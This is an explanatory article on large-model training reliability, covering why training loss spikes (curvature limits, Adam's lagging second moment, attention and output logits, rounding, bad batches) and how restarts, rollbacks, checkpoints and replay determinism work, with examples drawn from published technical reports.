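# Loss spikes, rollbacks and silent hardware faults in large-model training: what they change and whether to log them

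## Training runs, checkpoints and unplanned changes

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers who publish an account of a run usually give the recipe they planned to follow, which covers the model's design, the mix of data, and the settings and how they change over time. The actual run also includes crashes, returns to an earlier saved state, data that engineers chose to skip, settings they changed partway through, and sometimes a chip that computed a wrong answer without signalling an error. Each of these is an unplanned change, meaning anything that alters the course of a run and is not in its written recipe.

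### One training step

A training run repeats nearly the same step many times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, divides each step into three operations. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss scores those predictions by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the batch. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token, and a loss of 1.07 to about 34%.

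The backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. In the optimizer step, the training algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. Recent runs use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each.

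Most optimizers base each update on past gradients as well as the latest one. Adam, long the standard choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next update. These averages, called the optimizer state, take eight bytes per weight at full precision, compared with four for the weight itself. With the settings in *K2-Horizon*, a gradient's share of the first average halves about every seven steps, and its square's share of the second halves about every fourteen, so an abnormal gradient keeps influencing updates for a while after the batch that produced it.

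### Why thousands of chips must agree

No single chip can hold a large model or process the training data in time. Engineers therefore split each copy of the model across a group of chips and run many groups in parallel, each on its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. If one chip stops responding, its group is missing part of the model, and the other groups stall waiting for that group's gradients.

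One broken chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most developers use), a single failure could force a restart of the whole job, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at that scale at one every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training.

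If a chip computes a wrong gradient and keeps running, the error enters the pooled average, and every copy of the model applies it. The copies still match afterwards, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Some newer systems don't need every chip to stay in step, so a failure need not stop the run. Google trained the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) synchronously, but its software could continue with fewer chips while a failed section recovered. Salpekar and colleagues' system can similarly continue without a whole group of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, goes further by letting separate groups train at their own pace while a central program merges the results that arrive in time. A failure can still alter the run, because updates made during the repair use less data than the recipe specifies. Salpekar and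 colleagues found no significant effect on final model quality, though they extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs.

### Checkpoints, restarts and rollbacks

Developers usually protect a training run against failure by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which training can resume. *FailBench* (2026), a proposed test harness for recovery methods, describes the common practice as saving the weights and optimizer state periodically and replaying from the latest copy after a failure. A checkpoint may not restore other parts of the state, such as the exact position in the data. At twelve bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights needs nearly five terabytes per checkpoint, so developers do not save one at every step or keep them all. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones over time, and usually kept the one from every 5,000th step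 for evaluation.

Resuming from the latest checkpoint is a restart. Resuming from an earlier one is a rollback, and it discards the training done since. Suppose an invented run of 3,000 steps saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and forks twice:

| Segment | Resumes from | Steps trained | How it ends | Steps kept | Steps erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the beginning | 1–1,100 | a machine crashes | 1–1,000 | 1,001–1,100 |
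| B | step 1,000 (restart) | 1,001–1,830 | the loss spikes | 1,001–1,250 | 1,251–1,830 |
| C | step 1,250 (rollback) | 1,251–3,000 | training finishes | 1,251–3,000 | none |

After the crash, the latest checkpoint is at step 1,000, so the restart loses 100 steps. After the spike, the latest checkpoint is at step 1,750, but the engineers suspect that the trouble began earlier and go back to step 1,250, which discards 580 steps. The accepted trajectory is the chain of segments that leads to the final model. It consists of steps 1 to 1,000 from segment A, steps 1,001 to 1,250 from B, and the rest from C. The discarded ends of A and B are erased branches. The chips computed 3,680 steps in total, of which 3,000 are part of the accepted trajectory.

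Step 1,300 in this run happened twice, with different weights and possibly different data, so a step number alone does not identify a moment in training. An erased branch can affect the final weights only indirectly, through what the engineers do next. For example, if they respond to the spike by skipping the data around step 1,800, the accepted trajectory departs from the recipe because of an event on the erased branch.

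Published loss curves often show only the path that led to the final model. *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's report on its previous model, describes how they reconstructed a "clean" run by joining the checkpoints along that path, then also analysed the abandoned branches. The real tree had many more forks than the example, since the largest K2-Horizon model was rolled back 40 times during pre-training, the long first stage on general text.

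"Restart" and "rollback" describe how far a run went back, not who or what made the decision. Some developers, though, use "rollback" for any return to a checkpoint.

### When a rise in the loss counts as a spike

A loss spike is a sudden rise of the training loss well above its recent level, whether or not it recovers. The loss jitters from batch to batch anyway, so counting spikes requires a measure of ordinary jitter. The two K2 reports use a robust z-score:

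z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × rolling median absolute deviation)

The rolling median is the middle value of the loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation is the middle value, over the same window, of the distances between the loss and its rolling median. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A few extreme values barely change a median, so a spike has little effect on the median and deviation used to detect it. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike.

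In one case from *K2-Horizon*, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, with z at about 15. The typical fluctuation at that point was therefore about 0.18 / 15 = 0.012, which puts the threshold of z = 5 only 0.06 above the baseline, at a loss of about 0.95. A spike in this sense can be very minor. This one lasted a single step, and the loss then continued as before.

The score measures the height of an excursion at a single step, not its duration. In another excursion on the same model, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and the run was rolled back about 2,500 steps. To count a long excursion only once, the team groups steps into episodes. An episode begins when z passes 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

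The team also did not use z to decide when to roll back. Their automatic monitor checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2, and the single-step spike at 1.07 meets neither condition. Other researchers measure spikes differently. *MXNorm* (2026), a paper on keeping a network's internal values in range with less computation, sums how far the loss rises beyond three standard deviations, which gives one score per run rather than a count of spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) applies a robust z-score to single tokens and reports that a small subset of them, with losses above 100, accounts for most of the apparent height of a fast spike. Spike counts from different developers are therefore hard to compare unless the developers used the same definition.

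### Three kinds of unplanned change

An intervention is a deliberate change to a run's configuration, data or code while the run is under way, and it need not be a response to trouble. While training Llama 3, Meta raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematics and more recent web pages, and cut back data it had come to regard as poor. Meta reported few loss spikes in that run and no need to correct for divergence. The published account lists these changes but does not give the step at which each took effect.

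Automatic restarts involve no such choice. A machine fails, software relaunches the job from a checkpoint, and often nobody looks at it. The K2 team treats these restarts as routine operation, separate from interventions. Not every developer has this automation. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, describes staff submitting a new job by hand after each error. These manual restarts took staff time but were not attempts to change the run.

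Unplanned changes are getting harder to distinguish from interventions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper on a Chinese open-weight model family, describes a detector that responds to a loss spike with a short rollback and then switches the run into a different training mode for a period. The models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In the special mode, the router uses slightly older weights. People designed this response in advance, but software triggers it, so nobody chooses when the training procedure changes.

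Hardware faults differ from both because nobody designed or chose them. The hardest to deal with is silent data corruption (SDC), in which faulty hardware computes a wrong result without signaling an error. Engineers notice a crash almost at once. A program with silent corruption seems to run correctly, as *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) explains for scientific computing, and a checkpoint saved after the error may contain the corruption. Rolling back to such a checkpoint restores the corruption.

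A hardware fault is an "intervention" only in the causal sense, meaning that it sets the value of a quantity, such as a gradient or a weight, from outside the process that normally determines it. The word doesn't imply intention. This sense is useful because it lets us ask the same question about a faulty chip as about a changed data mix, which is how the model would have turned out otherwise. The difference between the two matters a good deal for accountability, because only the data change has a reason behind it that someone can be asked to explain.

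All three kinds can occur in one run. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model. It classed 47 as planned, a group that covers both firmware upgrades and operators' updates to the configuration or dataset. It attributed six of the other 419 to silent data corruption. The total does not show how many of the 47 changed what the model trained on.

### How an event can go unrecorded

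Some events go unnoticed. *Gemini 2.5* describes how Google's engineers immediately repeat any step with suspicious metrics and compare the results device by device. A fault that leaves those metrics looking normal would not prompt a repeat. Corruption can also affect only a tiny part of the model. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the damage to 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion. Those weights had jumped by more than ten million, and a smaller error in the same place would have been much harder to find.

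People notice other events but never record them. For example, an engineer restarts a job at night, or fixes a bug in the data-loading code, without making a note. There is little evidence for this, because outsiders can't easily show that a note was never made.

Developers also keep their records of these events private, or publish only a summary. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's engineers complain that published reports show only what worked and leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. They disclose that they started one of their own runs over after a trillion tokens. Developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", according to the *Salamandra Technical Report*. Partial disclosure is more common. Google gives one figure for the whole Gemini 2.5 run: about 4.5% of computed steps were replays or rollbacks. The discussion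 of instability in *DeepSeek-V4* describes the spike detector but not how often it fired.

These gaps look alike to a reader of the finished report, but they need different remedies. Better detection helps with events that nobody notices, and better record-keeping helps with events that nobody writes down. If a record exists but hasn't been disclosed, all that is needed is someone with the right to see it.

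How much these events matter depends on how they change the model, which the loss only partly shows. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* dropped about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with no corresponding loss spike, and had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The report does not attribute the drop to any fault or restart, but the result shows that measured ability can change greatly and temporarily while the loss curve stays smooth. The remaining questions are whether unplanned changes alter what a model learns, including how it behaves, and whether developers should log them so that safety auditors can examine them.

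## Why training loss spikes

A loss spike usually starts when an update moves the weights too far. The gradient gives the downhill direction at the current weights, but not how far the slope continues. A large enough step can therefore cross a valley in the loss and land higher up on the other side. The oversized step can come from the shape of the loss, old values in the optimizer state, numbers that grow out of control inside the network, rounding, or odd training data.

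### When a step overshoots

The simplest case has one weight, x, and a loss of ½λx². The number λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the minimum at x = 0. The gradient is λx, and plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, η:

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ). The distance shrinks if that factor is between −1 and 1. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum and farther away. With η = 0.1, the limit is λ = 20. At λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, so in ten steps the distance grows about 58-fold and the loss, which depends on the square of the distance, grows more than 3,000-fold.

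A real model has billions of weights, and the curvature of its loss differs by direction. The limit applies to the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Exceeding the limit in one direction is enough to destabilize training, even while the loss is still falling along the others.

Most spikes recover, which the one-weight example cannot explain because its curvature never changes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two weights and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form a curved valley along w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². With a learning rate of 0.25, training is stable only where the curvature is below 8. Near the point (3, ⅓) the curvature is about 9.1, so the weights bounce back and forth across the valley and the loss climbs. The bouncing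 also gradually shrinks the larger weight. Once the curvature drops below 8, the bouncing dies down and the loss falls again. The loss spikes and recovers without any change in settings, and the example contains no data that could be at fault.

Large networks tend to approach the stability limit as they train. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, summarise earlier work by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who found that curvature often rises until it passes this limit. A brief loss spike then moves the weights to a flatter region, and curvature starts rising again.

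Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so spikes should become rarer as a run's learning rate falls. *K2-V2* lists aggressive learning-rate schedules among the common causes of spikes, and the vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the most comparable *K2-Horizon* model, which has 32 billion parameters, only 52% of spikes came that early. Spikes can therefore stay common late in a run, and their timing alone does not show how much the learning rate contributed.

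### How Adam can oversize a step

Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. With g as the latest gradient, it updates its two running averages and then the weight:

m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new weight = old weight − η · m / (√v + ε)

The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages early in training, but that makes no difference here. If the gradient stays constant, the normalised step m/√v equals 1 and the weight moves by η, whether the gradient is large or small.

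Problems arise when the gradient changes faster than v does. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.0001 for a long time and jumps to 0.01, with β₁ = 0.9. At β₂ = 0.999, the first step after the jump gives m ≈ 0.00109 and √v ≈ 0.00033, so the normalised step is about 3.3. At β₂ = 0.95, √v is already about 0.0022, and the step is only about 0.5. If the gradient stays at 0.01, the gap widens:

| Steps since the jump | Normalised step, β₂ = 0.999 | Normalised step, β₂ = 0.95 |
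|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

The weight of old gradients halves in about 700 steps in the slower average and about 14 in the faster one. This example fixes the gradients in advance, but in a real network an oversized step can move the parameters to where the loss is steeper, making the next gradient even larger.

Developers commonly cap the overall size of the gradient, a practice called gradient clipping. This helps against one enormous gradient but gives less protection here, because a layer's very small gradients can grow a hundredfold without pushing the overall size past the cap.

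Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, worked out when this lag makes training unstable. For a single weight, Adam is stable while

ηλ/√v < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

which comes to 38 when β₁ = 0.9. The limit is higher than gradient descent's 2 because a bouncing weight produces gradients of alternating sign, which largely cancel in m. For a whole network, the same condition applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling.

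The first test used a loss of ½x², whose curvature is always 1. Gradient descent converges there at any learning rate below 2. Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked, even at far smaller learning rates, each time η/√v reached about 38. Here η is the learning rate and v is Adam's running average of squared gradients. As the loss falls, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective step η/√v grows until it crosses the limit. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, it crossed the limit at step 782. The gradients began to grow, but v kept falling until step 845 because older gradients still dominated the average. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v adjusted quickly enough that the loss only wobbled.

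Spikes appeared where the curvature was constant, so explanations based only on the shape of the loss need revising. The evidence from language models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues trained a model with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems and saw seven spikes at β₂ = 0.999. Before each spike, v for some layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, almost exactly β₂, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Their best indicator was the rescaled curvature in the direction of the gradient. A spike occurred when this stayed above the limit for three consecutive steps, a pattern that matched all seven. Computing the indicator for a step requires the value from the next step, so it works better as a diagnosis than as a warning. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 reduced the spikes.

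Bai and colleagues then trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times at β₂ = 0.999, and lower values consistently produced fewer spikes. The formal proof covers only the one-weight case, and they note that measuring curvature takes a great deal of compute much beyond 200 million parameters. In large runs, they expect the shape of the loss and the lag in v to act together.

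Planned changes can create a similar mismatch. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) built *COPUS*, a system that changes the batch size during training, and saw brief spikes when the batch grew. They attribute the spikes to v still reflecting earlier gradients when the system raises the learning rate along with the batch size. The higher learning rate may be enough by itself to cause the spikes, since a larger batch averages out more noise and tends to make gradients smaller. Either way, anyone who knows when the batch size changed can easily explain them.

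### Layers that almost stop changing

Lowering β₂ does not prevent every spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) covers four Meta models, all trained with β₂ = 0.95. The 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models trained smoothly, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the 546-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly, usually recovering within a dozen or so steps.

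In their explanation, the gradients of some early layers in large models become so small that ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update. If a gradient settles at 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the normalised step is about 0.01 instead of 1, and the layer almost stops changing. Its gradients then vary little from step to step, partly because large batches average out the noise. The rest of the network keeps changing until the layer handles a batch badly and its gradients rise above ε. Every weight in the layer then takes a nearly full-sized step at once. The combined update is large and poorly aligned with the direction of steepest descent, so the next gradients are larger still. Eventually the gradients vary enough for normal training to resume.

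Bai and colleagues found support for part of this explanation when they also saw gradients shrink in certain layers before a spike, in a model about 3,000 times smaller. But their one-weight example shows that the loss can spike under Adam without a frozen layer. Molybog and colleagues suspected Adam because every large run they knew of had used it or a close relative, and said that only a comparable run with a different algorithm could settle the matter. They also could not explain why the loss sometimes stays high after a spike.

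The advice on ε conflicts as well. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a two-layer network by raising ε to 0.1 as the spike began. But in a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate, Wortsman and colleagues found that raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge and lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. The two tests are not really comparable, because a large ε shrinks every step, which can help briefly but over a whole run leaves layers with small gradients almost untrained.

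### Growing attention logits and QK norm

Other instabilities begin with values inside the network. Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the network computes a query vector and a key vector. The attention logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into shares of attention that add up to one. Doubling both vectors quadruples the logit, and when logits are very large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token.

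Researchers at Google first dealt with this instability in a 22-billion-parameter vision model, and Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small language models by raising the learning rate. Every run whose largest attention logit passed about 10,000 diverged. They extrapolated from the smaller models to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they trained one. Attention collapsing onto one token cannot fully explain the instability, because it also appeared when they replaced softmax with a different function.

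The standard remedy is QK norm, which rescales each query and key to a fixed size before the dot product. For 128-dimensional vectors, this limits the logit to √128, or about 11, apart from a learned scaling factor. A 1.2-billion-parameter model with QK norm trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal.

QK norm has since become common. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* used it in every run to remove this source of instability, but the models still spiked, so QK norm addresses only one of several causes. Wortsman and colleagues also studied slow divergence, not the fast spikes that recover, so their results don't establish a fix for both.

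Other design choices matter too. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Sho Takase and colleagues showed in 2023 that controlling the scale of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and of the connections that carry values past each layer can prevent spikes. Later experiments did not test those conditions, but they support the broader idea that network design affects how easily a model spikes. For example, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* compared five pairs of 162-million-parameter runs. In every pair, the model whose normalisation layers had a learned scaling factor trained smoothly, and the model without it had fast spikes.

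### Output logits and rounding error

The last layer of a language model outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022, its engineers saw the logits drift to extreme values. They added a small penalty to the loss, known as z-loss, to keep the logits near zero. It worked, and many developers adopted it, but why it worked was unclear. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a shared drift should be harmless.

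*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* traces the harm to rounding. The gradients for the last layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average logit unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by a different √v, so the updates no longer cancel and the average drifts. Most developers do these calculations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that becomes coarser as numbers grow. It can represent logits of 1.5 and 2.0 exactly, but near 300 it can represent only even numbers. If both logits drift up by 300, they round to 302, and the model assigns the two tokens the same probability.

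The researchers tested this by changing only the precision of the last layer. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Models that stored and computed the last layer in bfloat16 failed first. Those that stored it in 32-bit precision but computed in bfloat16, the usual arrangement, failed later. Models that used 32-bit precision throughout the layer stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their logits grew too. This is good evidence that rounding, not the drift alone, caused the failures.

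Unlike in an ordinary spike, the loss looks healthy for most of the run and then climbs without recovering, so the researchers call these failures "time-bomb spikes". Z-loss, re-centring the last layer after each step, and training that layer with a simpler optimizer each prevented the spikes and kept the rounding error small. The researchers provoked the problem with unusually high learning rates, and caution that the findings may not fully carry over to larger models trained normally.

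Precision does not matter in every case. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, trained models on text descriptions of molecules and saw the loss spike and never recover. They tested possible causes one at a time. Switching to 32-bit precision or between three generations of GPU made no difference. Stronger weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero, only delayed the spikes. Models with fewer than ten layers did not spike at all. Two changes solved the problem, a lower β₂ and a design that normalises values before each block of the network instead of after it. They used LAMB, a relative of the Adam optimizer that also averages squared gradients, so the result agrees with Bai and colleagues that this average matters.

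### A bad batch or an unstable state

Engineers often suspect the data when the loss spikes, and sometimes they are right. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two spikes at the start of training a coding model at the software company JetBrains. It traces both to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times. The gradients in a normal batch partly cancel because the examples differ, but copies of one pattern all push the weights in the same direction. The team removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens.

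Repetitive data can lower the loss as well as raise it. Elsewhere in their report, Kojic and colleagues name the same kind of sequence as a source of periodic drops. Duplicated passages also caused 16 brief dips in each phase of training, which the team left alone after finding no measurable effect.

A model's loss on a piece of text can also depend on tiny details of the text. At the peak of one spike in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, a single prediction had a loss of 610. Replacing one token just before that prediction with a comma, with the weights unchanged, cut the loss to 12.7.

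Even so, several findings count against bad data as the main cause. PaLM's engineers retrained on the suspect batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that skipping such batches only delayed the next spike. Wadell and colleagues could not trace their spikes to any particular example, and the spikes returned when they shuffled the data differently.

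The two explanations are compatible. In the Adam example, the batch causes the jump in the gradient, and the optimizer state determines whether the resulting step is 3.3 or 0.5. Removing either the jump or the optimizer state's lag would prevent the oversized step, so an experiment that removes only one of them can make it look like the sole cause. Molybog and colleagues' theory also combines two causes, in that a rare batch destabilizes a layer that was already vulnerable.

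When spikes keep returning during a long run, the evidence favours an unstable training state as the cause, with the batch as the trigger. Very unusual data early in training, as with Mellum 2, may be enough to cause a spike even if the optimizer contributes little. The Mellum 2 report doesn't describe training on the same sequences from another state, though, so it can't rule out a contribution from the optimizer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, from November 2026, still lists the mechanism behind spikes in the largest models as an open problem.

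### Why the loss curve cannot identify the cause

Hardware faults can also cause loss spikes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into GPU calculations and produced short spikes in the loss, the gradient and the attention logits. The software problems above can produce the same signs. The one-step spike in K2-Horizon, from 0.89 to 1.07, could have come from an odd batch, an oversized Adam step or a faulty chip, and its shape on the loss curve isn't enough to tell which.

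A loss curve can even move when the model's behaviour has not changed. Halfway through training Mellum 2, the team moved from 32 machines to 16, and a secondary loss that measures how evenly the model spreads work among its experts suddenly fell. The software processes each batch in small pieces and scores each piece against a running average, which it resets at every step. With half as many machines, each one handled more pieces per step, so the average came closer to its true value before the reset and the reported loss was lower. Without a record of the move, someone reading the curve could easily have mistaken the drop for a real improvement.

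To find the cause of a spike, an engineer needs the batch, the weights and optimizer state from just before it, the settings in use, and a record of which machines ran the step. The engineer can then rerun the step on different hardware to look for a fault, or try another batch from the same state to see whether the data mattered. An intermittent fault may not show up in a rerun, and these tests are impossible without both a nearby checkpoint and a record of the position in the data.

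The right response to a spike depends on its cause. If the cause is repetitive text, the fix is a better data filter. If the optimizer's running average of squared gradients is lagging, the fix is a lower β₂. If the cause is a faulty chip and the engineers blame the batch, they will discard good data and leave the chip running.

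## How restarts, rollbacks and data skipping work

When a run stops or its loss jumps, engineers usually go back to a checkpoint, whatever the cause. Whether the run then repeats its earlier steps exactly depends on what the checkpoint contains and the order in which the machines add numbers. Engineers may also change something before resuming, such as the data, and from then on the run departs from its training recipe.

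### A restart from failure to resumption

After a machine fails, operators or their software must find and remove it, because a job relaunched on the same hardware may fail again. They then choose a checkpoint to restart from. The latest one isn't always usable, since a crash can interrupt a save and leave an incomplete file, so the monitoring system in *K2-V2* goes back only to checkpoints that have been fully written.

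Every machine then reloads its part of the model, and none can continue until all have finished. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, timed this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In one run on text and images, start-up took 751 seconds:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Starting the job on the cluster | 23 |
| Setting up communication between machines | 130 |
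| Building the model in memory | 118 |
| Coordinating the checkpoint load | 76 |
| Downloading the checkpoint | 300 |
| Loading the parameters | 104 |

The download is slow because thousands of processes read the same few files at once. Making extra copies of those files in advance cut checkpoint loading time by 41% in a test on 2,048 GPUs.

The run also has to repeat the steps it lost. This run saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and took 19.2 seconds per step. A crash at a random moment therefore loses 100 steps on average, which adds 32 minutes of repeated training to the 12.5 minutes of start-up.

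Many restarts have causes other than broken hardware. Chen and colleagues found clusters of restarts in which developers were updating code or tuning settings, including four restarts in 111 minutes. These changes are interventions, and a log that records only the time of each restart would miss them.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

ByteDance's checkpoints hold the model's parameters, the optimizer state, the state of the data loader (the software that feeds text to the model) and some other metadata. They take up between 1 and 10 terabytes. An exact replay needs at least the following:

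| Item | What happens if the restart loses it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training has to start over |
| Optimizer state | The next updates are the wrong size |
| Learning-rate position | The schedule starts again or jumps to the wrong rate |
| Random-number state | Random choices come out differently, such as which connections to switch off for a step |
| Data-loader position | The run repeats or drops data |
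| Loss scaler | Gradients may overflow or round to zero for a while |
| Monitoring statistics | The spike detector has no baseline to compare with |

The loss scaler matters mainly for runs in fp16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent very small numbers. Such runs multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and adjust the factor as training goes on. The bfloat16 format covers a much wider range and usually doesn't need loss scaling.

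Losing the optimizer state tends to make the first updates too large. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v). Both start at zero, and Adam corrects for this early in training. On the first update after a reset, the correction makes the ratio m/√v equal to 1 or −1 for practically every weight, so each one moves by the full learning rate. Later in training, gradients keep changing sign, so m is usually much smaller than √v and most weights move less.

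Teams that discard the optimizer state on purpose can compensate with a lower learning rate. When the team training the largest model in *K2-Horizon* switched to a new data mix, it kept only the weights, restarted the learning rate at one ten-thousandth of its peak, and raised it back up over 1,000 steps.

Adam's bias correction depends on how many steps the optimizer has taken, so a restart must restore that count as well. If the averages m and v are intact but the count restarts at one, then with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 the correction multiplies m by 10 and v by 20. The first update is then 10/√20, or about 2.2, times too large. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bug, where a run diverged after resuming because code had overwritten the optimizer's step variable. Engineers had needed three days to find it by hand.

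An error in the data position is harder to notice, because the loss may look normal. In the invented run from the first section, a machine crashed after step 1,100 and training resumed from step 1,000. If the data loader starts again from the beginning, it will repeat text the model has already seen. If it carries on from batch 1,101, batches 1,001 to 1,100 will have no effect on the final model, because they were used only on the erased branch. At K2-Horizon's batch size, those 100 batches would contain 3.4 billion tokens.

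Data loaders also read ahead to keep the chips supplied. The checkpoint must therefore record the last batch the model trained on, which may be well behind the last one the loader read. For its multimodal runs, ByteDance avoids much of this difficulty by computing the order of the whole dataset in advance, so the position in the data is just a place in a fixed list.

### Why a replay can still differ

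Even with everything restored, a replay may not give the same weights, because computers round the result of each addition and the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

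A training step adds up gradients from thousands of chips. The communication software may pass partial sums around a ring or combine them in a tree, and the two methods add the numbers in different orders. Changing the number of machines, or how the model is divided among them, also changes the order. A restart can keep the same layout if it only replaces one broken machine, but it generally can't if it runs on half the cluster.

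Results can also vary because some software libraries time several versions of an operation when a job starts and choose the fastest, which may differ each time. They can also vary when an operation lets many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

A difference in the last digit of one weight then affects every later calculation that uses it, and the two runs gradually drift apart. This drift is part of clean-run variation, the difference between runs with the same recipe and no fault, so a replay that produces different weights is not by itself evidence of an error.

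Developers can remove most of this variation with enough work. Google built PaLM's training system so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bit-for-bit identical results. Zhou and colleagues describe this as rare, because it meant controlling the entire hardware and software stack. On a mixed cluster, a single library upgrade can break this reproducibility.

### How OpGuard finds the first difference

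OpGuard, built at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, finds bugs by comparing a suspect run with a reference run that should compute the same thing, such as one using an older version of the code. It looks for the first operation whose results differ by even one bit.

The engineers start both runs from equivalent checkpoints with the same data order and random numbers. They also fix the choice of library routines and the order in which chips combine their results. They don't fix the timing of threads inside custom code, because correct code should give the same answer whatever the timing. The comparison then has three stages:

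1. A short trial of each run identifies the operations that both perform, such as a matrix multiplication or an attention block.
2. During the full replay, OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each of these operations. It does this by combining their bits, which avoids storing the numbers themselves.
3. Afterwards it matches the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that one run merged or performed in a slightly different order. It reports the first matched pair that differs, and a full comparison of the underlying numbers confirms the mismatch.

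The comparison requires exact equality, even though small differences are common, because no single tolerance suits every operation. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but serious in a loss. When the researchers removed the controls on randomness and arithmetic order and accepted differences up to 0.001, the system found the same operation as before in only 7 of 20 bugs.

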